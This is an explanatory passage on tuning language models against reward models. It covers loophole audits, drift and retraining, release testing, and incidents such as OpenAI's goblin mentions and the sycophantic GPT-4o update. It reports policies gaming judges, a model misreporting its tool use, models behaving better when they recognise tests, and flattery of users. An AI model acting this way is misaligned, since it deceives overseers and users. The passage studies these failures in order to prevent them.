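A constraint replaces the fixed weight with a minimum standard. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual form, in which training maximises one reward while the others must stay above set thresholds. The furniture company could maximise quality while requiring 98% of replies to follow company policy. A common method adjusts the weight *w* on compliance after each batch:

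$$w \leftarrow \max\{0,\; w + \eta\,(0.98 - \text{measured compliance})\}$$

With η = 5, a batch at 94% raises the weight by 0.2, and a batch at 99% lowers it by 0.05. The team no longer has to guess the weight, but the weight can overshoot and swing back and forth. Compliance can also average 98% overall while being much lower in refund disputes. The policy can exploit the compliance check like any other reward.

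A constraint can also limit the proxy reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues that starts with a trial run without a KL penalty to find the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaks. The real run then trains the model to reach that value while staying as close as possible to the reference model. The trial run requires frequent checks of the gold reward, and the team must repeat it for every new reward model.

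### Dropping random rubric criteria

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary may always satisfy the "well organised" criterion, whatever the answer contains. Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly removed some criteria from each rubric at every step, leaving at least three. They scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

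Suppose replies A and B each lead their groups by 4 points, A because of one criterion worth 4 and B because of four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being absent, both replies lead by 2 points on average. But A's lead is either 4 or 0, while B's usually lies between 1 and 3. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from improving on many criteria than from exploiting one. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

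For the 8-billion-parameter policies, the gold judge gave these scores on questions from outside the training data. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

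The method requires a one-line change and no extra calls to the judge, and it hardly changed the reward on training prompts. It mainly slowed the decline. On science questions, the policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a team that stopped each run at the right moment would have gained little from dropout. It is more useful when gold checks are rare, because it limits the loss from stopping too late. Almost every result comes from a single training run, and dropping 60% of the criteria on medical questions did worse than dropping none.

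Duplicate criteria make random dropping less effective. If two criteria both require the return period, dropping half of the criteria at random removes both only about a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and keeping or dropping each group as a whole raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The furniture company should probably exempt its criterion against forbidden promises from dropping, because otherwise half the training steps would not penalise them. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest such exemptions but did not test them.

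### Discounting fragile scores

The advantage of a response is its reward minus the average reward for its group. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ono and colleagues assume that much reward hacking comes from advantages with the wrong sign, and they estimate how easily each sign could flip.

The method uses the list of numbers from which the reward model's last layer calculates a response's score. It divides the size of the response's advantage by the distance between that list and the group's average list. The result, Δ, is the smallest change to the last layer's weights that would reverse the advantage's sign. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much error to allow for.

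Suppose two replies both have an advantage of 0.6, but one is at a distance of 2 from the group average and the other at a distance of 12. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first keeps two-thirds of its advantage. The second has its advantage multiplied by −1, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries and general instructions. A larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the gold verdicts, and the table shows how often each policy beat a reference response:

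| Task and policy | Before tuning | No protection | Ensemble of three | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
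| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The sign method added almost no time to a training step. When the smallest policy was trained on summaries, the method's final gold reward was higher than the peak of the unprotected run, so stopping that run at its best point would not have matched it. The method helped most with scarce preference data and small reward models. With the 3-billion-parameter policy on summaries, its lead of 1.3 points was within the variation between runs.

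The ensemble did worse than no protection on all four summary tasks, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal. This may explain part of the difference, although larger reward models did not help in the one case they checked. The evidence for ensembles is less consistent than the 2023 results suggest.

The sign method has limits too. It still needed a KL penalty, and at β = 0.001 the policy trained with it collapsed, as did the unprotected policy. It requires access to the reward model's internal numbers, so it can't be used with a judge model that returns only a verdict. And if the reward model is confidently wrong about a whole class of replies, the signs for those replies will still look robust.

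### Finding loopholes before training

A team can look for weaknesses in its judge before the policy does. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes rewards it. They multiply the two rates and call the result exposure. With 256 replies per training step, the furniture company might find:

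| Fault in the reply | Share of replies before tuning | Share the judge credits | Rewarded replies per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have checked the order record | 3% | 40% | 3.1 |
| Promises an exception | 1% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Thanks the customer and answers nothing | 0.2% | 90% | 0.5 |

The judge is worst at catching the empty thank-you, but the policy will probably exploit the false claim first.

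Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with 14 known tricks, such as answering only "Thought process:". In 36 runs against seven judges, the policy exploited a trick in 12. The first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Predictions recorded before training were also right in nine of ten further runs.

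*SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs on coding tasks, found that exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When few responses in a group earn a reward, each rewarded one gets a large advantage, so an accepted trick counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard prompts as on easy ones. Moving from easy to hard prompts made exploitation worse, and sampling more responses per prompt made it start sooner. Using a simulator to choose and order the prompts delayed its onset by 96.6%.

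The audit takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of the number in one training run, and about 12 hours on a modest graphics processor. But they had to plant the tricks in a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, because it almost never produced them naturally. The method covers only tricks that somebody has thought of, and it predicts the first exploit better than later ones. When the researchers blocked the dominant trick in two runs, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. The furniture company should therefore fix every serious weakness on its list before training.

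A language model can attack a rubric to find weaknesses that nobody has listed. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write responses that met every criterion but contained a serious defect. Another model then revised the rubric until it marked the response down, for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics picked the better response in 77.1% of test pairs, against 74.0% for the best competing method, and training with them produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons. A support lead could do one round by hand in an afternoon by trying to write a terrible reply that earns full marks.

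### How Amazon tuned Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon combined several of these measures in September 2026. The team trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. They left tuning against a learned reward model until last, because that reward was the most open to exploitation and putting it last kept its influence short.

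The reward came from an open 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Training on one unfiltered public prompt set damaged coding and instruction following. Another set had complex prompts that the reward model could not score reliably, so the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning got worse. The team settled on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF after removing those with empty or broken example responses.

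A linear length penalty lowered the scores of overlong responses, but only when the original score was positive. A team that copies this rule should check how many of its long responses score above zero, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and the penalty doesn't apply to responses that score below it.

Every five steps, the team recorded the reward model's average score on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a public test outside the training set. The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

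Because the five-step check used the same reward model as training, it could show whether improvement carried over to new prompts, but not whether the policy was exploiting the reward model. The independent evidence came from Claude's verdicts and the other benchmarks. The Arena-Hard gains may be slightly overstated, because the team had watched scores on those prompts during training.

### Where a small team should start

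The first measures to put in place are the log, the saved checkpoints and the gold score, along with the KL penalty that most tuning software already includes. Without a gold score, the team cannot tell whether any other measure has helped. Once these are in place, early stopping requires nothing more, and in the Rubric Dropout experiments it would have provided most of the available benefit.

The team should next audit the judge and rubric, which takes only days and can prevent a failed run. It should then respond to the faults it actually finds, with a length penalty for padding or a constraint for broken company rules. If it trains on a rubric with many criteria, it could also try dropping a third of them at random at this stage, since that is a small change.

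Weight sweeps and ensembles can wait, because sweeps require more training runs and ensembles require more reward models. The sign method takes little compute, but the team has to modify its training algorithm, and most of the evidence comes from policies of 3 billion parameters or fewer. None of the three would reliably fix the fault in the furniture company's log. Annotators had rewarded reassuring promises without checking them, so five reward models trained on those labels would all give such promises high scores. The company should spend the money on new labels from annotators who can see what each customer is entitled to.

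## Drift: why a reward model goes out of date and when to retrain it

The furniture company buys the new labels and trains a third reward model on them. When the team approves the model, it matches the annotators' choices on 74% of 500 test pairs. Four months later the team wants to start another tuning run, so it has 500 fresh pairs labelled, and the model matches only 68% of them. Practitioners call this kind of decline "drift". The reward model hasn't changed since it was trained, but the replies, the customers' messages or the annotators' standards now differ from those in its training data.

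### Four causes of drift

| What has changed | Example at the furniture company | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes different replies | Since the last release, replies offer a repair before a refund | Accuracy falls on current replies, even to old messages |
| Users ask different things | The company starts selling an assembly service | Accuracy falls on the new topic and holds on the others |
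| The guidelines or the annotators are different | A new vendor's annotators dislike long apologies | Current annotators contradict the old labels on the same pairs |
| A provider has replaced the judge model | The hosted model behind the rubric gets an upgrade | The same stored replies get different verdicts |

Only the last of these changes the grader itself, so it can happen overnight. The others usually build up over weeks, except when the company rewrites a rule. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu, Xu and colleagues report that many reward models become less accurate when the subject or difficulty of the questions changes.

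Drift is easy to confuse with exploitation, because in both cases the reward model misjudges current replies. However, a policy can exploit even a newly trained reward model. The direction of the errors helps to tell the two problems apart. For each of several hundred messages, the team can pair a reply from the new policy with one from the old policy, then compare the reward model's preferences with those of annotators. If the reward model prefers the new reply in 80% of pairs and annotators prefer it in 52%, the reward model overrates the new policy's replies, which points to exploitation. If both prefer the new reply in about 60% of pairs but disagree about which pairs, the errors run in both directions and drift is more likely.

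Exploitation and drift need different remedies. After exploitation, the team returns to an earlier checkpoint and looks for the weakness in the labels or rubric. After drift, it collects new labels, or uses an old judge model if the provider still offers it.

### A diagnosis with a thousand labels

To find the cause, the team needs labels on old pairs as well as fresh ones:

1. Draw 500 messages from the past two weeks, have the policy in service write two replies to each, and have annotators label the pairs under the current guidelines.
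2. Have the same annotators relabel the 500 old test pairs under the current guidelines, without seeing the old labels.
3. Measure how often the reward model matches each set of new labels.
4. Have a second annotator label a few hundred pairs from each set, to measure how often annotators agree with one another.

At 50 cents a pair, the planning figure from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the first two steps cost about $500. If the reward model originally matched 74% of the old labels, the results suggest different causes:

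| Match on old pairs, relabelled | Match on fresh pairs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 74% | No measurable drift |
| 74% | 68% | The replies or the messages have changed |
| 68% | 68% | The guidelines or the annotators have changed |

The furniture company gets 73% and 68%, so its standards have probably stayed the same. To separate the two remaining causes, the team can have the current policy answer the old messages and then label those replies. A low match would mean that the policy's replies have changed, while a high match would leave the new messages as the likely cause.

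The team should check that the fall is real before it spends more. The standard error of the difference between 74% and 68%, with 500 pairs each, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{500} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{500}} \approx 0.029$$

The fall of 6 points is about two standard errors, which is barely enough to act on, because the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 12 points. A team that tests every month and retrains whenever accuracy falls by two standard errors has roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm a year, if the tests are independent. To detect a true fall of 6 points four times out of five, the team would need about 900 pairs in each sample.

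Breaking the result down by topic can settle the question with labels the team already has. Suppose 100 of the fresh pairs concern the assembly service, and the reward model matches 48 of them, no better than guessing. On the other 400 it matches 292, or 73%. The gap of 25 points is more than four standard errors, while the overall fall was barely two. The company therefore needs more labels on assembly rather than a whole new dataset.

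Measured accuracy can also fall when the reward model is as good as ever. Tuning often makes a policy's replies more alike, and annotators then disagree more about which is better. Under the formula for the ceiling on measured accuracy, if agreement between annotators fell from 75% on the old pairs to 64% on the fresh ones, that alone would lower the reward model's measured accuracy from 74% to 68%. Without the fourth step, the team would blame the reward model for a drop caused by pairs that are harder to judge.

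Annotators who agree with one another 75% of the time will reverse about a quarter of the old labels when they relabel them, even if nothing has changed, so the team should suspect a change of standards only when the share is clearly higher. A pattern in the reversed labels is better evidence than their number. If most of them favour the shorter reply, the new annotators have a different view of length, and the company has to decide whether it shares that view before it trains on their labels.

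The team can check a judge model for drift by rescoring stored replies. Verdicts may vary a little between runs of the same model, so the team needs to know how often they normally change. Suppose 96% of verdicts on 300 stored replies normally stay the same from one run to the next, and one week only 88% do, a drop of more than three standard errors. Senior staff can read the 36 changed verdicts to find out whether the new judge is stricter, more lenient or better. Even a better judge is a problem in the middle of a training run, because the policy's reward changes for reasons unrelated to its replies.

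### Retraining on a schedule or on evidence

Developers have regularly refreshed reward models since the early chatbots. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits a 2022 Anthropic paper with the first use of repeated rounds. Anthropic had found that its reward models were unreliable at high scores and attributed this to a lack of data there. As a policy improves, it writes more responses that are better than nearly anything in the training pairs, so only labels on the newer policy's responses can fill the gap. Meta also used repeated rounds for Llama 2 in 2023, and Lambert counts 14 stages in its data collection. These precedents show that large developers found repeated rounds worth paying for, but they are not controlled comparisons with a single round.

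A fixed retraining schedule is easy to plan around, which helps because annotation vendors need weeks of notice. But it can waste money on unnecessary retraining and respond too late to real changes. Retraining only when measured accuracy falls avoids that waste, but it brings false alarms and a delay while the team confirms the fall. Cursor hardly has to choose between the two, because it retrains on a five-hour cycle using reactions to the current model.

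For a team that tunes a few times a year, the best time to test the reward model is shortly before each run, because an outdated model does no damage while nobody uses its scores. The furniture company could order a small batch of labels before every planned run, use them first as a test, and order more only if the test shows a need. After a known change, such as a rewritten return rule, it should not wait for a test. The affected labels immediately become wrong, and a random sample might contain too few return messages to reveal the problem.

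### What to keep from earlier rounds

Once the team has new labels, it has to decide what to do with the old ones. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of labelling, reward model training and policy tuning, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. In each round, this larger model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model and tuned a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

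Training on the labels from all rounds gave the highest gold reward. Training on only the newest labels did worse, and training on an equally small sample from all rounds did only slightly better than that. All three methods beat a single round. The first policy's gold reward turned negative once its KL divergence passed about 200, while the gold rewards of policies from later rounds stayed positive.

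Keeping all the labels may have worked better largely because there were more of them, four times as many by the fourth round. That is still a good reason to keep labels a team has already paid for. But the simulated annotator's preferences never changed, so the old labels in this experiment were as correct as the new ones. The result therefore supports keeping old labels when drift comes from a changing policy, but not when the company has abandoned the rule they were made under.

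The furniture company can therefore keep its pairs on deliveries, damage and returns, and add 1,500 on assembly. It should drop or relabel the pairs that were labelled before annotators could see what each customer was entitled to, because annotators favoured replies that made empty promises.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry over information from earlier rounds by averaging the scores or the weights of all the rounds' reward models. With the smallest reward models, neither method did better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores came close to the result of keeping all the data, but it requires the team to run every old reward model during tuning.

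### Starting afresh or training further

A team can train the new reward model from the original starting model or continue from the previous version. Continuing takes less compute and keeps the scores on roughly the same scale. However, the team must either train on old pairs again, which encourages memorisation, or leave them out, which risks losing what the model learned from them. Wolf and colleagues started from the original model in every round but did not test continuing from the previous version. With 6,500 pairs, starting from the original model takes little time and lets the team rebuild any version from its list of training pairs.

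The policy's starting point made a large difference in the same experiments. Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round. Its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models had improved by then. Starting from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights improved results steadily but could not recover the worst runs.

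The furniture company started its second run from the version in service, which is riskier than starting from the fine-tuned model. This risk is smaller for a team that chose its last checkpoint by gold score than it was in the simulation, where the KL penalty was only 0.0001 and every run lasted 6,000 steps.

### Comparing scores from two versions

The old reward model gives the current replies an average score of 1.3, and the new one gives the same replies an average of 0.4. Each version can add its own constant to the scores for a prompt, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean the new model is stricter.

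The team can remove the constant with fixed reference replies. It stores one ordinary reply to each of several hundred messages and subtracts its score from the score of any new reply to the same message:

| | New reply | Reference reply | Difference | Predicted chance that the new reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 65% |
| New reward model | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 69% |

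The two versions nearly agree about the reply, even though the new model's raw score for it is much lower. The reference replies should be of middling quality, because if they are very poor, every new reply beats them easily and the comparison gives little information.

Versions can also differ in how widely their scores vary, which changes the effect of β and the balance between combined rewards. Before each run, the team should measure the standard deviation of the new version's scores on the stored replies and rescale those scores to match the old version's standard deviation. Wolf and colleagues standardise scores for a similar reason before they compare a reward model with the gold model.

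Reference replies make scores from different versions comparable, but the team has to test both versions on the same recently labelled pairs to find out which is more accurate. It should save each version's scores on the reference replies alongside that version, so that anyone can later check what a score of 0.8 meant in a given run.

### Reweighting old labels

If drift comes from the policy, a team may be able to update the reward model without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it on the old pairs but give more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a pair is

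$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w|x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(y_w|x)\;\pi_{\text{then}}(y_l|x)}$$

where π_then is the policy that wrote the two responses and π_now the current one. If the current policy is twice as likely to write one reply and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. With unlimited data, this produces the same reward model as training on labels for the current policy's responses.

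With real data, the weights become too large. If each of a reply's 100 tokens is 10% more likely than before, the whole reply is about 14,000 times more likely, and a pair of such replies would have a weight of 190 million. A few pairs would then dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which reduces 190 million to 1.02. They then apply another adjustment, which made little difference in their tests.

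In tests on summarization, an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. On short chatbot requests, the gains were only about 3 points.

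The corrected reward model may not deserve most of the credit. After each retraining, the researchers also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. A comparison with one seed separates some of the effects:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
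| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference alone accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. None of these runs retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the rest could come from the weighting or just from retraining. Retraining alone is a plausible explanation because the weights are so close to equal.

In these tests the policy resumed from where it had stopped and kept improving, unlike the policies that did so in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. The KL penalty was 500 times larger than in the simulation, which probably prevented the early damage that later rounds could not undo.

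To reweight its labels, a team needs the probability of each response under the policy that wrote it. It can record these probabilities when it collects the labels, or keep the old checkpoints and compute them later. Reweighting does not help with the other causes of drift. The furniture company has no labels on assembly to reweight, and changing the weight of a label made under the 30-day return rule does not correct it.

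### Labels from the policy's own progress

Another way to avoid new human labels is to assume that tuning improves the policy's answers. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) update the policy with DPO on pairs ranked by the reward model. They then pair each new answer with the earlier policy's answer to the same prompt, label the new one as better, and retrain the reward model on these pairs and some earlier ones.

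The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, rose from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval-2, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers and corrects the score for length. Three rounds of DPO with an unchanged reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more prompts to train the policy. The updated reward model improved from 84.7 to 87.0 on RewardBench, almost entirely because its reasoning score rose 9.3 points. It also helped a different policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which scored 46.8% on AlpacaEval-2 after training with it and 42.0% after training with the original.

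Mixing the earlier pairs with comparisons of old and new answers worked best. Leaving out the comparisons lowered the policy's AlpacaEval-2 score by 6.3 points, and leaving out the earlier pairs made the reward model slightly worse, probably because it forgot some of what it had learned. Shi and colleagues also start each reward model from the original one to avoid overfitting to repeated prompts.

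This method is weak because it assumes that the newer answer is better. Suppose the furniture company had used it at step 1,200 of its second run. Staff preferred the new replies in only 51% of comparisons, so almost half of the automatic labels would have been wrong. The phrase "we'll make this right" also appeared in 55% of the new replies, compared with 2% of the old ones. It would have appeared only in the reply labelled better in 54% of pairs and only in the reply labelled worse in 1%, so the next reward model would have learned to reward it even more.

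As precautions, Shi and colleagues drop pairs in which the current reward model strongly prefers the older answer, keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate, and stop if that rate is below 60%. But all three steps rely on the same reward model, so a policy that has learned to exploit it passes every check. Shi and colleagues warn that over-optimization may occur if the rounds continue without limit. A team that likes the low cost should have people label a few hundred of the pairs in each round, and stop when the labelers no longer prefer the newer answers.

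### Whether retraining can entrench mistakes

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that repeated retraining carries a risk even when the labels are correct. An ordinary tuning algorithm treats the reward model as fixed, but the policy's responses become training data for the next reward model and so influence how its future responses are scored. If the policy concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates, the next round of labels will cover few others. The paper claims that retraining on such data reinforces the errors that the policy exploits, and calls the result alignment collapse.

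"Reinforces" is a strong word when the labels are right. Annotators who can check a promise will mark down an empty one, and its score will fall. In the paper's own informal account, the reward model corrects one overrated kind of response after the policy has already moved on to another. Errors do grow from round to round if the labels share them, as when automatic labels favour a new catchphrase or annotators like flattery.

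The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adjusts each response's reward by an estimate of how retraining on that response would change its score. It lowers the reward if the score would fall, since the response is probably overrated, and raises it if the score would rise. The exact correction requires the true preferences, which a product team doesn't have, so the researchers also estimate it from the two latest versions of the reward model. Suppose the old version scored a reassuring promise 1.5 points above the reference reply and the new version scores it only 0.9 above. The drop suggests that the promise is still somewhat overrated, so the correction lowers its reward further. But if mistaken labels had raised the score, the same rule would wrongly increase the reward even more.

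The test on a language model was small. The policy had 1 billion parameters and trained for 500 steps on one prompt each, with responses of at most 32 tokens, and only the reward model's last layer could learn. A response's true quality was defined by how probable a frozen copy of the starting model found it, which is a poor stand-in for human judgement. Another model then compared the tuned policies' answers to 817 questions designed to test truthfulness:

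| Remedy, compared with standard retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Using two reward model versions | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Only the version in the second row is available to a product team. Its lead is significant in the paper's one-sided test (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Neither test accounts for variation between training runs, and there was only one run of each kind.

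The clearest collapse occurred in a toy problem without language, in which a policy picks a point in a ten-dimensional space and a tiny network predicts the reward from the last 50 samples. With standard retraining, the policy failed to reach the best point. Using a larger network or keeping all past samples largely removed the problem, but keeping only 500 samples did not reliably help. Both solutions require fewer resources than the proposed remedy, and a team has other reasons to adopt them.

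The evidence for refreshing is stronger. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed over successive rounds when the team kept all labels, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained after four. In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loop for advertisements inside chatbot answers. They retrain a click predictor on reactions to the current model before each tuning round. The predictor's accuracy and the advertising revenue rose together, but a language model simulated the users, and continued training could explain part of the rise.

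Retraining the reward model more often does not always help, however. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by retraining after every 100,000 training samples than after every 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect that PPO needs time to recover after each change because it has to relearn how to predict reward. A team that retrains within a run should let the policy settle before changing the reward model again.

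For the furniture company, collecting new human labels before each tuning run is frequent enough. The company can choose pairs that guard against the narrowing Gauthier and colleagues describe. If every new pair contains two replies from the current policy, the labels give no information about kinds of reply the policy no longer produces. The team could use two current replies in 1,200 of its 1,500 new pairs, and pair a current reply with one from the original fine-tuned model in the other 300. Those 300 would also show whether people still prefer the tuned policy to the original model.

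## Evaluating a retuned model before and after release

The furniture company retrains its reward model with the new labels on assembly and tunes the policy again. The candidate explains assembly bookings much better than the version in service, but the team can no longer rely on earlier test results for returns, refunds and safety, because tuning has changed the weights (the numbers inside the model) that produce all of its replies.

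OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how far the effects of a narrow reward can spread. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality with a reward for that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, the reward tended to be higher for responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

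Users complained that the model had become too familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning creatures such as goblins asked colleagues to count the mentions. The habit had not shown up as a drop in test scores. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures even more often. These mentions were mostly harmless, but the warm tone that the furniture company rewards could spread in the same way, and customers could then mistake a friendly refusal for a yes.

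### The checks in order

The team runs the quickest checks first, so that a bad candidate fails before anyone spends a day reading its replies. A candidate reaches customers only after it has passed the first four checks.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Wrong answers to known questions on any topic | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| Safety tests | Harmful answers to hostile or high-risk messages | Harm in ordinary, friendly conversations |
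| Blind human comparison | Which version's replies people prefer | Rare faults, and faults that readers like |
| Expert trial use | Odd tone and habits, especially in long conversations | How often a problem occurs |
| Small A/B test | Changes in what customers do | Faults that customers enjoy, and harm that appears later |
| Staged release | Faults too rare for the A/B test | Anything that nobody monitors |
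| Rollback | Nothing new, but it limits the damage | Replies that customers have already acted on |

An offline test gives the candidate and the current version the same stored questions. The company has 250 questions about returns and refunds, and it needs similar sets for topics that nobody meant to change. Rerunning the current version each time helps catch mistakes in the test itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) originally reported HealthBench scores from a misconfigured test, and OpenAI corrected them 19 days later.

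Stored questions cover only what somebody thought to ask. To fill the gaps, a team can replay recent conversations, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes. The team removes the old model's last response from each conversation, has the candidate write a new one, and counts the faults. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four GPT-5-series releases, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of fault. They then compared the predictions with real traffic.

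When a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. A set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it correctly in 7 of the 13. The replay's predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but a few were much worse. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator and present the result as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The real figure was 35.2. It also predicted that 10.6 of every 100,000 responses would encourage emotional dependence, but the real figure was 32.1. Over all 20 faults, the replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

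Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce. The replay also generates only one new response per conversation, so it can't show how users react to the candidate over several turns. But it is much more realistic than traditional tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with users.

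The furniture company can run 5,000 recent messages through both versions and compare the replies topic by topic, using the measures it already logs during training. Its safety tests should include a message about a wardrobe that fell on a child and a request for another customer's address.

In the blind comparison, a program shuffles the two replies, and readers can check both replies against the order record. Support leads then hold whole conversations with the candidate model and write down anything that bothers them, even if they can't say why.

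Before it sees any results, the team should decide which measures can block a release. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false alarm rate for each, an unchanged model would trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time. Only a few measures, such as accuracy on refunds, should block a release automatically. If any other measure triggers an alarm, someone should read the replies.

### Why the reward model cannot approve the release

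Tuning trains the model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, so a high score mainly shows that this training worked. In the company's second run, the checkpoint with the highest reward model score was barely better than the version already in service. Meta's model of heart reactions predicted A/B test results well, but only for versions that had not been tuned to score well on it.

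The same problem arises with a judge model that uses the training rubric and with user signals. If thumbs-up ratings were part of the reward, a higher thumbs-up rate in the A/B test is weak evidence that customers are better off. The release decision needs measures that training did not use, such as staff verdicts or repeat contacts, on messages that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

A team can still use the reward model's score to block a release. If the candidate scores lower than the current version on the reward it was trained on, something has probably gone wrong in training or in the reward service.

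### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of its main models, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second account gives more detail. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Developers often tested many small changes separately for each update, then combined them in a single model. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and to the freshness of its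 data. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, while the ratings favoured agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible, because adding any reward to a weighted sum reduces the share of the others. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called all this an early assessment. The accounts give neither the reward weights nor results for versions without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

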